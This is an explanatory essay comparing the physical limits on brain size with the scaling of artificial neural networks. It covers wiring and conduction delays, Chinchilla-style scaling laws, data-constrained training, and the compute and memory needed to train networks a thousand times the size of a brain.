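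A brain also has to connect its neurons. The grey matter of the cortex holds the cell bodies, most of the synapses and the short local fibres. The white matter beneath it consists of long fibres called axons, many wrapped in myelin, a fatty insulation that speeds up their signals. In 2000 Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski described a scaling law in which white matter grows faster than grey matter as mammal brains get larger. Hofman puts the exponent at about 4/3, so a cortex with ten times the grey matter would have about 21 times the white matter. White matter makes up 9% of a pygmy marmoset's brain and about 35% of a human's.

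Wiring would take up far more room in the brain if every neuron connected to every other. A group of U neurons would then need U × (U − 1) connections, which is 90 for ten neurons and nearly a million for a thousand. In *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter*, Wen and Chklovskii (2005) calculated the resulting conduction delay, the time a signal takes to travel from one neuron to another. The volume of a fully connected block grows with the number of synapses, roughly U², so its width grows as U^(2/3). Signals would cross a block of 10,000 neurons in about a millisecond, but they would take seconds to cross one with the roughly 10 billion neurons of the human neocortex.

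Brains avoid this by connecting densely only over short distances. In Wen and Chklovskii's model of a whole brain, each neuron has many local connections and just one long fibre. This arrangement reduces the delay across the neocortex to about 20 milliseconds in a human and 0.6 milliseconds in a mouse.

Thicker fibres might seem an easy way to cut the delay further, since the speed of a myelinated fibre rises in proportion to its diameter. But the space a fibre takes up rises with the square of its diameter, so thicker fibres push the neurons further apart. In the model, the two effects cancel exactly. If N neurons each send out one long fibre of diameter D, and these fibres fill most of the brain, the brain's width is about √N × D. The signal speed is B × D, where B is about 5 metres per second for each micrometre of diameter. Dividing the width by the speed gives

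delay = √N ÷ B

and the diameter has dropped out. A brain with 100 times as many neurons would have ten times the delay, about 200 milliseconds, however thick its fibres were. The estimate leaves out the space that local connections occupy, and Wen and Chklovskii trust it only to within a factor of ten.

In species with larger brains, most of the fibres joining the two halves of the brain are about as thin as in smaller brains, but a few are much thicker, according to *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter*. The fastest fibres carry signals across the cortex in 1 to 5 milliseconds. Thickening only some fibres is a compromise, because thick fibres are faster but take up more space and use more energy. *Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons* notes that much of this energy use continues even when the fibres carry no signals.

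Packing neurons closer together would shorten the axons that connect them, but axons are already about as thin as they can be. Axons carry signals by opening and closing protein valves called ion channels, and heat alone can open one. A thick axon has so many channels that one accidental opening makes no difference. But the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that in an axon 150 to 200 nanometres in diameter, a single accidental opening can set off a spike. Scientific American reports that the brain's thinnest axons probably already produce about six false spikes per second, and that slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

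### Hofman's maximum

Hofman thinks the wiring problem sets a maximum useful size for a primate brain of about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the present human volume. In measurements from monkeys, apes and humans, grey matter grows as brain volume to the power 0.985, and white matter as brain volume to the power 1.241. If the trend continued, white matter would fill about half of a 3,000-cubic-centimetre brain. The cortex and its wiring would take up a growing share of the brain, leaving less for the cerebellum, the brainstem and the other parts beneath the cortex. The volume of these parts would peak when the brain reached 3,575 cubic centimetres, then shrink to zero at 8,750.

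In Hofman's model, the parts beneath the cortex reach their greatest volume when the whole brain is 3,575 cubic centimetres, while the cortex keeps growing past that point. To call that size the peak of processing power, he has to assume that a larger cortex can't make up for having less of everything else. He also assumes "constant design", meaning that a much larger primate brain would keep the proportions of today's. He acknowledges that new structures might evolve or existing areas might become more specialised.

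The calculation is also very sensitive to the exponent for white matter. If we lower the exponent from 1.241 to 1.1 and keep the modelled human brain the same, the peak moves from 3,575 to more than 50,000 cubic centimetres. Because of this sensitivity, extending the curve to two and a half times the largest brain in the data can't give a reliable maximum.

Some other mammals' brains exceed Hofman's limits. An African elephant's brain is well above 3,500 cubic centimetres, and a sperm whale's, at the 9.2 kilograms mentioned earlier, is slightly above 8,750. These examples show that a brain with different proportions can exceed the limits, though they don't contradict a rule fitted to primates. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* found that rodents and primates follow separate curves for white matter. *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter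 Ratio in Mammalian Species* compared more groups of mammals and concluded that no universal rule relates white matter to grey matter.

Two other models that Hofman cites put the best size in the same region. One is based on the folds of the cortex, which get narrower as brains grow and leave less room for fibres to pass in and out. In that model, the total area of these openings is greatest at a brain volume of 2,800 cubic centimetres. The other, by Cochrane and colleagues, is based on the trade-off between connections and signal speed. It puts the best size at about twice the present volume, with today's brain performing 20% to 30% below the optimum. Both models assume the existing kind of brain. If any of the three is right, wiring didn't stop human brains from growing beyond about 1,350 cubic centimetres, since a larger brain would have performed better. Laughlin doubts that there is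 a hard limit, and expects each addition to bring a smaller benefit than the last.

### Can a circuit be too large to learn?

Dhruva Raman and Timothy O'Leary, researchers at Cambridge, looked for a size limit in how neural circuits learn. In *Fundamental bounds on learning performance in neural circuits* (Raman and O'Leary, 2018), they set up a "teacher" network with fixed random connections and trained "student" networks of different sizes to reproduce its outputs. Every student was large enough to do this perfectly. The researchers added errors to the feedback that the students learned from, since a brain's information about its own mistakes is imperfect. The larger students still learned faster and ended up more accurate. When the researchers also made the strength of every connection fluctuate at random, as real synapses do, performance improved with size only up to a point, beyond which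 larger students did worse.

Spare connections help because they give the network more ways to reach the right answer. A change in the wrong direction is then spread over many connections and does less harm. But each connection also adds its own random fluctuations, and the total grows with the number of connections. In a simplified form of the mathematics, a network with N connections suffers harm of

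A/N + B × N

plus an amount that doesn't depend on N. A comes from errors in the learning process and B from the noise in individual synapses. The harm is smallest when N = √(A/B). Because B grows with the fourth power of the synaptic noise, halving the noise makes the best size four times as large. With no synaptic noise, B is zero and there is no size at which a network becomes too large.

The result appeared in PNAS in 2019, with A. Perez Rotondo as a third author. In the University of Cambridge's announcement, *Does a bigger brain make you smarter?*, O'Leary calls the best size for a particular task a "sweet spot". The announcement also suggests that excess noisy connections might help explain some learning disorders, including some forms of autism, though the simulations didn't test this.

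The sweet spot applies to a circuit learning one task, so it is a weak limit even on brains. A larger brain could contain more circuits, each close to its own best size. The theory is a reason not to keep adding synapses for the same task, but it sets no maximum number of neurons for an animal with many tasks to learn.

Ordinary digital networks don't meet the assumption that creates the sweet spot. A parameter in computer memory keeps its value until the program changes it, and Raman and O'Leary point out that artificial networks have no unavoidable noise of this kind. Training does add randomness, because a network usually learns from a small sample of its data at each step. But that noise is in the feedback, and in their model larger networks cope better with noise in the feedback.

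Rounding is a closer match to synaptic noise. Storing each parameter with only a few bits introduces a small error into each one, and the errors add up across the network. Engineers can reduce them by using more bits during training, which takes more memory. The theory might apply more directly to experimental chips that store each weight as an analogue physical quantity, such as an electrical charge, which can drift much as a synapse does.

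### Did three kinds of animal reach the same limit?

Some people in debates about AI argue that brains have already reached a general limit. Elephants, whales and humans evolved large brains separately, and in each case growth stopped at around 100 billion neurons. Energy can hardly have been the limit for whales. A blue whale's brain is about 0.007% of its body mass. If whale brain tissue used as much energy per kilogram as ours, the brain would need about 75 watts. By the usual rule relating metabolism to body mass, a 100-tonne animal uses very roughly 20,000 watts at rest, so a brain ten times larger would still need only about 4% of the total. Since whales never evolved such a brain, the argument goes, extra neurons must have stopped being useful.

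The neuron counts differ more than the argument implies. The African elephant has three times as many neurons as a human, but the human cortex has about three times as many as the elephant's and five times as many as the minke whale's. So neither the human brain's total of 86 billion neurons nor the cortical count of the elephant or the whale is an upper limit.

More neurons might also make a whale more capable without leaving it more offspring. A blue whale has no hands and feeds on krill by the mouthful, so it may have little use for better problem-solving. Even a small disadvantage would then be enough to stop whale brains from growing. Human ancestors could use tools and language, so they probably had much more to gain from a larger brain. But the extra food it required and the danger it added to birth were also much greater burdens for them than for whales, which may be why human brains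 stopped growing. Both species may have stopped before reaching the limit of what a larger brain could do.

The three groups also inherited the same basic kind of neuron, with the same unreliable channels and slow fibres, so if they did reach a common limit, it may be a limit on neurons. Gerhard Roth, a neurobiologist quoted by Scientific American, observes that bees, octopuses, crows and mammals have remarkably similar circuits for vision, smell and navigation. This may mean that the design is close to the best one available. But evolution selected only among designs built from living cells, which did not include metal wires.

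We would expect brain size to plateau if intelligence had a general limit, but also if neurons use a lot of energy and are slow. The plateau is therefore very weak evidence about the limits of systems made of anything else.

### How large could a brain be before signals took too long?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares the two kinds of signal in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage reprinted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. He asks how large a system could be if a signal has to travel between any two of its parts and back within 10 milliseconds. In that time a signal moving at speed v covers a distance of v × t, where t is the time allowed. Half of this is the distance out, so the system can be at most vt/2 across. A sphere of that diameter has a volume of

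(π/6) × (vt/2)³

The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres per second, so a signal can cross a sphere 0.6 metres wide in 5 milliseconds. That sphere has a volume of 0.11 cubic metres, about 80 times that of a human brain. Bostrom's figure for an electronic system is 6.1 × 10^17 cubic metres, which is eighteen orders of magnitude larger and about the size of a dwarf planet. His figure assumes the same crossing time and corresponds to signals at about 70% of the speed of light. At the full speed of light, the sphere would be 1,500 kilometres wide, with a volume of 1.8 × 10^18 cubic metres.

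The volume grows with the cube of signal speed, so the answer for brains depends heavily on which fibres we choose. By Wen and Chklovskii's figures, a myelinated fibre one micrometre thick carries signals at about 5 metres per second. At that speed the sphere is 2.5 centimetres across, with a volume of about 8 cubic centimetres, much less than a human brain. People evidently think well enough with many connections that exceed Bostrom's 10-millisecond limit, so intelligence doesn't require meeting it. His 0.11 cubic metres is also too generous, because a brain wired throughout with its fastest fibres would have little room left for neurons.

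The calculation shows that the speed of light would not prevent a computer the size of a building, or even a country, from exchanging signals as quickly as a brain does. But a computer's parts also work much faster than neurons, and signal delays may cancel that advantage. Bostrom gives a neuron's peak rate as about 200 spikes per second, or one every 5 milliseconds. In that time, a signal in the fastest fibres can travel 60 centimetres, several times the width of a brain. A 2-gigahertz processor takes half a nanosecond per step, during which light travels only 15 centimetres. A signal crossing a 100-metre building at two-thirds of the speed of light takes half a microsecond, or 1,000 processor steps. Relative to the speed of its parts, a large computer therefore has longer internal delays than a brain.

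A large machine can still be useful despite those delays, but it works better if it keeps most communication local, as brains do. The calculation leaves out how much data the links can carry, how much power the machine needs and whether the extra size makes it more capable.

### What happens to these limits in a machine

Mark Changizi, a theoretical neurobiologist, used the wiring problem to argue against building large artificial brains. In a post on Science 2.0, he called a bigger brain "an engineering nightmare" and advised two then-current projects, the Blue Brain Project and IBM's SyNAPSE, to look for ways to achieve intelligence without a large brain. He reasoned partly that brain size relative to the body predicts intelligence better than absolute size does, but Deaner's work on primates contradicts this.

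The wiring problem also changes in a computer. A connection between two artificial units is usually a number in memory rather than a separate fibre. The same physical wires can carry the signals of billions of connections, so a new connection takes up memory and computing time but doesn't push other units apart. If every unit connects to every other, the number of connections still grows faster than the number of units. Designers limit the added computation, for example with a mixture of experts.

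The table classes each limit as biological only, shared with machines, or replaced by a different one.

| Limit on brains | In a digital machine | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Food | Replaced | The owner has to pay for electricity, and can spend far more than a body can |
| Heat | Shared | Chips also have to get rid of heat, though a building has more room for cooling than a skull |
| Birth | Biological only | Nothing has to pass through a pelvis |
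| Long childhood | Replaced | Training takes time and money, but copies of the finished network don't need to repeat it |
| Volume of wiring | Replaced | Memory and the traffic between chips become the constraint |
| Conduction delay | Shared | Signals travel much faster, but so do the steps that wait for them |
| Noise in very small parts | Shared | Tiny transistors also become unpredictable, though engineers can change the design or correct errors |
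| Noise in stored connections | Biological only | Digital memory holds a parameter steady, and rounding errors are adjustable |
| Hofman's maximum | Biological only | It depends on the proportions of a primate brain |

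## Why does a larger network learn better?

Most of the limits on brains are weaker or absent in computers, but a larger network is worth building only if the extra size makes it better at something. More connections can store more facts, but it is harder to see why they would help with problems that need few facts. Astral Codex Ten's *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?* uses the example of a pattern puzzle from an IQ test, which a person has to solve within a minute. Why would 150 billion neurons be more useful here than 100 billion? A larger store of past puzzles can't be the whole answer, because a gifted beginner can do better than someone who has practised on thousands of them.

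### A richer set of functions

Mathematically, a network is a function, and training is a search for a useful one. A friend of the author, quoted in the essay, compares this to drawing a curve with short straight lines. Using more lines makes it possible to match the curve more closely. Similarly, a network with more parameters can come closer to a complicated rule, such as one for solving puzzles. If the network is too small, no setting of its parameters expresses the rule, so training cannot find one.

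This must be true of very small networks, but we can't tell from it whether a network that is already large gains anything by growing. A smaller network might only need more training to catch up. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) presents a model in which the smaller network never catches up, because it can't learn some of what the data contain even with unlimited examples.

### Less crowding

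A language model represents each token as a direction in a space, and probably does the same with more abstract concepts. The number of dimensions is the network's width, which is how many numbers it passes from one layer to the next for each token. A space has room for only as many directions at right angles to one another as it has dimensions, so a network with a width of 4,000 has room for 4,000. A typical model has more than 50,000 tokens to represent, so many of its directions have to overlap, which is called superposition. When one concept is active, the concepts that overlap with it look slightly active too, which adds noise to the network's later steps. A wider network has more room, so the overlaps are smaller. The essay suggests that a brain with less crowding could test possible answers to a puzzle more accurately before losing track of the problem.

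Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied the effect of crowding in a toy network that compressed up to 10,240 features into far fewer dimensions and then recovered them. In one version, the network represented only the most common features, and its error depended on how common the omitted features were. In the other, it represented all the features with some overlap, and its error fell in inverse proportion to its width, unless a few features were much more common than the others. The error fell this way because, when many directions share a space of m dimensions, the average square of the overlap between two of them can be as small as about 1/m.

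Liu and colleagues examined four families of openly published language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The overlaps between tokens again shrank roughly as 1/m, and the part of the error that depends on size fell as 1/m^0.91. Doubling the width therefore nearly halves that part of the error, but it requires almost six times as many parameters, since the number of parameters rises roughly as the width to the power 2.5.

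This is good evidence for the crowding explanation because it comes from real language models and the numbers match. But it only shows that two trends match, without testing what happens when crowding alone changes in a real model. The toy network also leaves out the layers that do most of a model's processing. Liu and colleagues expect those layers to matter more above 70 billion parameters, where developers have mostly made models deeper rather than wider. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) cites later experiments on language models that support the relationship with width.

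### Many partial solutions at once

Training starts from random values, so some of a network's units happen to begin closer to a useful answer than others. A larger network has more of these lucky starts. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018), Frankle and Carbin trained small networks to recognise images and then removed 80% to 90% of the connections, sometimes more. They reset the remaining connections to their original starting values and trained again. The reduced network was at least as accurate as the full one and took no longer to train, but it did far worse when they gave its connections new random values. Frankle and Carbin conjectured that large networks are easier to train because they contain more small networks that might have lucky starting values.

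*Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) describes a similar experiment. Each example is a string of 50 ones and zeros, and the answer depends on whether five particular positions contain an odd number of ones. There are far too many possible strings to memorise, so the network has to discover which five positions matter. The researchers trained a network with 100 hidden units, kept the five most important units, reset them to their starting values and trained them alone. These five units learned quickly, unlike most random sets of five. On another toy problem, *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) found that the accuracy of such reduced networks rose smoothly with the width of the original, and was nearly perfect once the original had 128 to 256 hidden units.

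These experiments alter the network directly, so they are stronger evidence of cause than the trends in language models. But the networks were tiny, and nobody has shown that lucky starts account for much of the difference between a language model with a billion parameters and one with a trillion.

### A formula for the gain

Researchers measure a language model's error by its loss. This is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model with a loss of 2 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

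Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) showed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls predictably as networks grow. Doubling the number of parameters reduced loss by about 5%, as long as the network had enough data and training. Larger networks also needed less text to reach the same loss. Kaplan and colleagues therefore recommended spending most of any extra computation on size, so that ten times the computation would train a network 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Several laboratories then trained networks with hundreds of billions of parameters on only about 300 billion tokens.

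Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that these networks were too large for the amount of text they had learned from. They trained more than 400 networks, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted this scaling law to the results:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be certain what a writer will put next. A/N^a is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

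Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The size term is 406.4 ÷ (7 × 10^10)^0.34 = 0.083 and the data term is 410.7 ÷ (1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 = 0.163. Adding E gives a predicted loss of 1.94. The table compares Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier model that took about the same computation to train, and with three imaginary networks.

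| Network | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Brain-scale, Chinchilla's data | 10^14 | 1.4 trillion | 0.007 | 0.163 | 1.86 |
| A thousand times larger again | 10^17 | 1.4 trillion | 0.001 | 0.163 | 1.85 |
| Chinchilla with ten times the data | 70 billion | 14 trillion | 0.083 | 0.086 | 1.86 |

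If the amount of text stays the same, the loss can't fall below 1.85, which is E plus the data term, however many parameters the network has. Going from Chinchilla's size to 10^14 parameters achieves almost all of the possible reduction, and going on to 10^17 lowers the loss by less than 0.01 more. Ten times the text would lower Chinchilla's loss about as much as 1,400 times the parameters. These figures are extrapolations, since the formula was fitted to far smaller networks.

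Small differences in loss can matter a lot. The formula gives Chinchilla a loss only 0.06 lower than Gopher's, but Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%.

### How much text for each parameter?

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text, so with a fixed amount of computation, a developer who doubles the parameters has to halve the text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the loss is lowest when parameters and tokens increase in equal proportion as computation grows. A hundred times the computation should be used for ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. In practice, this means about 20 tokens per parameter.

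Their advice differed from Kaplan and colleagues' partly because of how the earlier team trained its networks. Training normally makes large adjustments to the parameters at first and smaller ones towards the end. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every network and took some of their measurements partway through, before the adjustments became small. This made short training look worse than it was, and so extra text looked less valuable. Most of the earlier team's networks were also much smaller than the later team's.

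The formula in the 2022 paper also needed correcting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from one of that paper's graphs and refitted the formula. They found that the published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the paper's advice of about 20. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the constants had made the fit worse. The corrected values, E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37, do give about 20 tokens per parameter. With them, unlimited parameters would still lower Chinchilla's loss by only 0.08, while ten times as much text would lower it by about half that.

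According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, the figure of 20 gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use of a model may prefer to train a smaller one on far more text, because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

### Is the brain too large for its data?

The largest language models learn from about 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language as a person encounters by adulthood. Mordecki estimates that a person encounters 10^8 to 10^9 words by then, while the largest models train on about 10^13 words or tokens. *Once Upon a Time* (2025) gives the same range for a 13-year-old, extrapolated from a study of children's surroundings.

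By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, even the smallest brain-scale network, with 10^14 parameters, should learn from 2 × 10^15 tokens. That is two million times the higher estimate for a person, a billion words, which would suit a network of only 50 million parameters. Some people in debates about AI conclude that the human brain is already too large for a lifetime of data, and that a larger one would be wasted.

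This misapplies the rule, which is about how to divide a computing budget between network size and data. Under the rule, a developer with a brain-sized network and a billion tokens would have done better to build a smaller network and collect more text. A child can't get more conversation by having fewer neurons. When the amount of data is fixed, the formula always predicts better results from a larger network.

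The scaling law predicts that a larger network learns much more from the same data. With the published constants and 1 billion training tokens, the predicted loss is 3.9 for a network of 50 million parameters and 2.9 for one of 100 trillion. The smaller network would need about 240 billion tokens to reach the same loss as the larger one. This supports the argument that people can learn from so little data because they have large brains.

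But the same formula suggests that size can't be the whole explanation. The data term keeps the larger network's loss at 2.9, which a network of only 25 million parameters would reach with unlimited text. Both predictions are rough, because a billion tokens is less than any network in the original study was trained on, and the formula assumes that each token is used only once. Loss is also an odd measure of a child's learning, since a child can learn to talk and reason without being good at predicting web pages.

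People also learn from more than words. They see, hear and touch things all day, and they can act and watch what happens. Twenty years of waking life last about 4 × 10^8 seconds, so 2 × 10^15 tokens would require taking in 5 million tokens every second. Whether the senses supply that much depends on how we convert experience into tokens, and there is no agreed way to do this. Most of what we see has barely changed from a moment before, so the useful amount must be much smaller than the raw signal. People born blind also learn to talk and reason well, which suggests that vision can't make up for most of the missing words.

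Evolution might also count as a kind of training, since natural selection has tested brains over hundreds of millions of years, and a newborn's brain is not a random network. But the human genome has about 3 billion letters of at most 2 bits each, so it holds at most 6 × 10^9 bits, far too few to set the strengths of 10^14 synapses one by one. Evolution therefore probably passes on something closer to a good design and good learning rules than to a trained network. Engineers also give their networks a design and a learning rule, but they have had only a few decades to improve them.

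Both objections mean the gap in data is smaller than the word counts suggest, but nobody knows by how much. They also make the rule of 20 harder to apply to a brain, because we don't know what value to use for D.

### Larger networks with a fixed amount of text

Experiments can test directly whether size helps when data are scarce. This matters to AI developers because the computation they use for training has been growing about fourfold a year, while the text on the web grows by about 3%. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained networks on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on the number of passes through them.

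With the usual training method, a network of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million. The larger network overfitted, meaning it learned accidental details of its training text that were no use on new text. The remedy was stronger weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step of training. With weight decay up to 30 times stronger than usual, the loss fell steadily from 150 million parameters to 1.4 billion, even though the largest network had 140 times as many parameters per token as the rule of 20 recommends.

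Kim and colleagues fitted their own curve to these results:

loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is in billions of parameters. The exponent is three times the one in the Chinchilla formula, so the benefit of size arrives much sooner. It also runs out sooner. At 1.4 billion parameters the network is already within 0.04 of the limit of 3.43, and a brain-scale network could gain no more than that from the same text. The usual method never got below 3.75 and would need 2.29 times as much text to reach 3.43.

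Training several networks separately and averaging their predictions worked better than making one network larger. Together, three networks of 300 million parameters beat the 3.43 limit for a single network of any size. When Kim and colleagues extrapolated to infinitely many networks of unlimited size, the limit fell to 3.17, which the usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to match. The best combination they trained, five networks of 1.4 billion parameters, matched the usual method with 3.75 times as much text. One proposed reason is that each network happens to learn different useful patterns in the text, which fits the idea that size helps by letting a network try many partial solutions at once.

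In a further experiment, Kim and colleagues had eight networks of 300 million parameters generate text, then trained a new network of the same size on that text and the original 200 million tokens. The new network kept 83% of the group's improvement and reached a loss of 3.36, below the limit for a single network trained in the ordinary way. So a small network had room for most of what the group had learned, but had failed to learn it from the original text alone. Even when only one network of that size generated the text, the new network outperformed it. Some of a large network's advantage therefore comes from being better at finding good solutions, and better training can give a small network part of that advantage.

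Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, repeated this kind of experiment with five sizes of network, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and four amounts of text, from 100 to 400 million tokens. In the Chinchilla formula the size and data terms are separate, so extra text should lower the loss by the same amount in every network. In the experiments, it helped larger networks more. Xu and colleagues proposed a formula in which the two terms interact:

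loss = E + (A/N^r + B/U^(r/(1+a)))^(a/r)

Here U is the amount of text, not counting repeats, and r sets how sharply the network passes from being limited by its size to being limited by its data. When both formulas were fitted to the three smaller amounts of text, the new one predicted the results for 400 million tokens with a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for Chinchilla's. The new formula still has a floor set by the data, and it also implies that a large network has more to gain from each addition to its experience. Hiding random words in some of the training text also helped, by about as much as having 1.3 times the text.

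The arrangement of connections can matter as well as their number. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) studied sparse networks, in which many connections are set to zero. It found that a constant measuring how long repeated training on the same data stays useful rose from 4.4 in ordinary networks to about 6.9 in networks with half their connections missing. Brains are far sparser, but nobody has shown that sparseness explains how quickly people learn.

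All these networks were small, and a fivefold reduction in text could explain only a small part of the 10,000-fold gap. The reduction can be larger in narrower tasks. When Kim and colleagues trained an existing 3-billion-parameter model further in mathematics, a group of eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens slightly outperformed a single model trained on 73 billion in the standard way.

People still seem to learn more from a single example. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) compared people with a GPT model in a game where the player sees one or more numbers and judges which others belong with them. People readily guessed a wider rule from one number, while the model rarely did so until it had seen several. The game tests learning from a prompt, which doesn't change a model's parameters, so it is only indirect evidence about training.

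*Baby Scale* (2026), which trained models on the speech that individual children hear, attributes models' greater need for data to several likely causes, including their design, how they train and the kind of language they learn from. In the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on about as much language as a child gets, the most promising improvements have come from changes to the design and the training task. The brain's size is probably one reason people learn from so little data, but the evidence from networks suggests it is not the main one.

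## Could a network a thousand times the size of a brain be built and trained?

The amount of arithmetic needed to train a network depends heavily on how much data it learns from. Under the usual rule for how much text to use, training a network with 10^17 parameters would take more than two billion times as much arithmetic as the largest known training run. A network with 10^14 parameters, the low end of brain scale, might need only about four times as much as that run if it were a mixture of experts, which uses only a few of its parts for each token.

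### The training bill

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the total computation is

C = 6 × N × D

for N parameters and D tokens. Under the compute-optimal rule of 20 tokens per parameter, this comes to 120 × N².

Epoch AI, a research institute, lists the training of xAI's model Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 300 trillion tokens of high-quality text exist, which developers may use up between 2026 and 2032. The table compares three dense networks, which use every parameter for every token, with these figures for compute and text.

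| Parameters | Tokens needed | Training FLOP | Compared with Grok 4 | Compared with the stock of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 2 × 10^15 | 1.2 × 10^30 | 2,400 times | 7 times |
| 10^15 | 2 × 10^16 | 1.2 × 10^32 | 240,000 times | 67 times |
| 10^17 | 2 × 10^18 | 1.2 × 10^36 | 2.4 billion times | 6,700 times |

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second. If all 20 million ran at full speed on one network, training would take nearly two years for the smallest of the three, 190 years for the middle one and 1.9 million years for the largest.

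Training computation for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a run would reach 1.2 × 10^36 FLOP about 13 years after Grok 4, but developers would be unable to fund that growth long before then. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Epoch AI expects that the leading developers could be using most of the world's AI chips within a few years. After that, even fourfold annual growth in computation would require spending to more than double every year, which is feasible only if AI makes the whole economy grow much faster.

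Growth in training compute may already have slowed. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly the same as its successor. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A forum post, backslashN's Shortform (2026), adds that this figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. One reply notes that the largest models could still have used more, since Kaplan wrote only "most".

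### Fewer active parameters and less text

Kimi K3 uses about 4% of its parameters for each token. If a larger network used the same proportion, training it on a given amount of text would take 25 times less computation than if it used all its parameters. If the right amount of text depends on the parameters used for each token rather than the total, the network would also need 25 times less text, and training would take 625 times less computation. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, base the amount of text on total parameters, but they treat the right rule for such networks as an open question.

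| Training FLOP | 10^14 parameters | 10^15 parameters | 10^17 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 20 tokens per parameter | 1.2 × 10^30 | 1.2 × 10^32 | 1.2 × 10^36 |
| 4% active, 20 tokens per parameter | 4.8 × 10^28 | 4.8 × 10^30 | 4.8 × 10^34 |
| 4% active, 20 tokens per active parameter | 1.9 × 10^27 | 1.9 × 10^29 | 1.9 × 10^33 |
| Dense, 10^13 tokens | 6 × 10^27 | 6 × 10^28 | 6 × 10^30 |
| 4% active, 10^13 tokens | 2.4 × 10^26 | 2.4 × 10^27 | 2.4 × 10^29 |
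| Dense, 10^9 tokens | 6 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^26 |

At 20 tokens per active parameter, a network of 10^14 parameters would train on 80 trillion tokens, about a quarter of the estimated stock of text, and would need only four times Grok 4's computation. A network of 10^17 parameters would still need about 270 times as much text as the stock contains.

The lower rows of the table are not based on the rule. They assume a fixed amount of text, about 10^13 tokens, which is what the largest models already train on. With 4% of its parameters active, the largest network would then take 2.4 × 10^29 FLOP to train, about 480 times as much as Grok 4. But the Chinchilla formula predicts that, without more text, its parameters beyond 10^14 would bring almost no gain.

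The last row uses a billion tokens, roughly the most words a person encounters by adulthood. Training a dense network of 10^17 parameters on a billion tokens would take about as much computation as training Grok 4 did. With present methods, the network would learn far too little to be useful, and each further pass through the text would take the same amount of computation again. But if someone found a way for a network to learn as much from a billion words as a person does, computation would no longer be much of an obstacle to training a network a thousand times the size of a brain.

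### Storing the parameters and moving them

10^17 parameters fill 50 petabytes (5 × 10^16 bytes) at half a byte each, the precision Moonshot uses for most of K3's weights. The best flash memory stores about 30 gigabits per square millimetre (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Physical Foundation Models*), so 50 petabytes need about 13 square metres of chip. If each layer of chip is 50 micrometres thick, the stack has a volume of about 0.7 litres, half that of a human brain. Real drives take up far more room because they also need casing, wiring and cooling.

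Reading the parameters is harder, because a dense network uses all of them for every token. A link that carries one terabit per second would take more than four days to deliver 50 petabytes, so AI chips have fast memory next to the processor. Wright and colleagues use the example of a chip that holds 192 gigabytes and can read all of it in about 25 milliseconds. Holding 10^17 parameters would take 260,000 of these chips, and holding 10^15 would take 2,600. According to a commenter on the forum essay *My picture of the present in AI*, Google links 9,216 chips with this much memory into a single group, which could hold three copies of the 10^15-parameter network.

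Training takes more memory, because the computer also keeps a precise copy of each parameter and running averages of its recent adjustments. A common method uses 16 bytes per parameter, so training 10^17 parameters would fill the memory of more than 8 million of the same chips.

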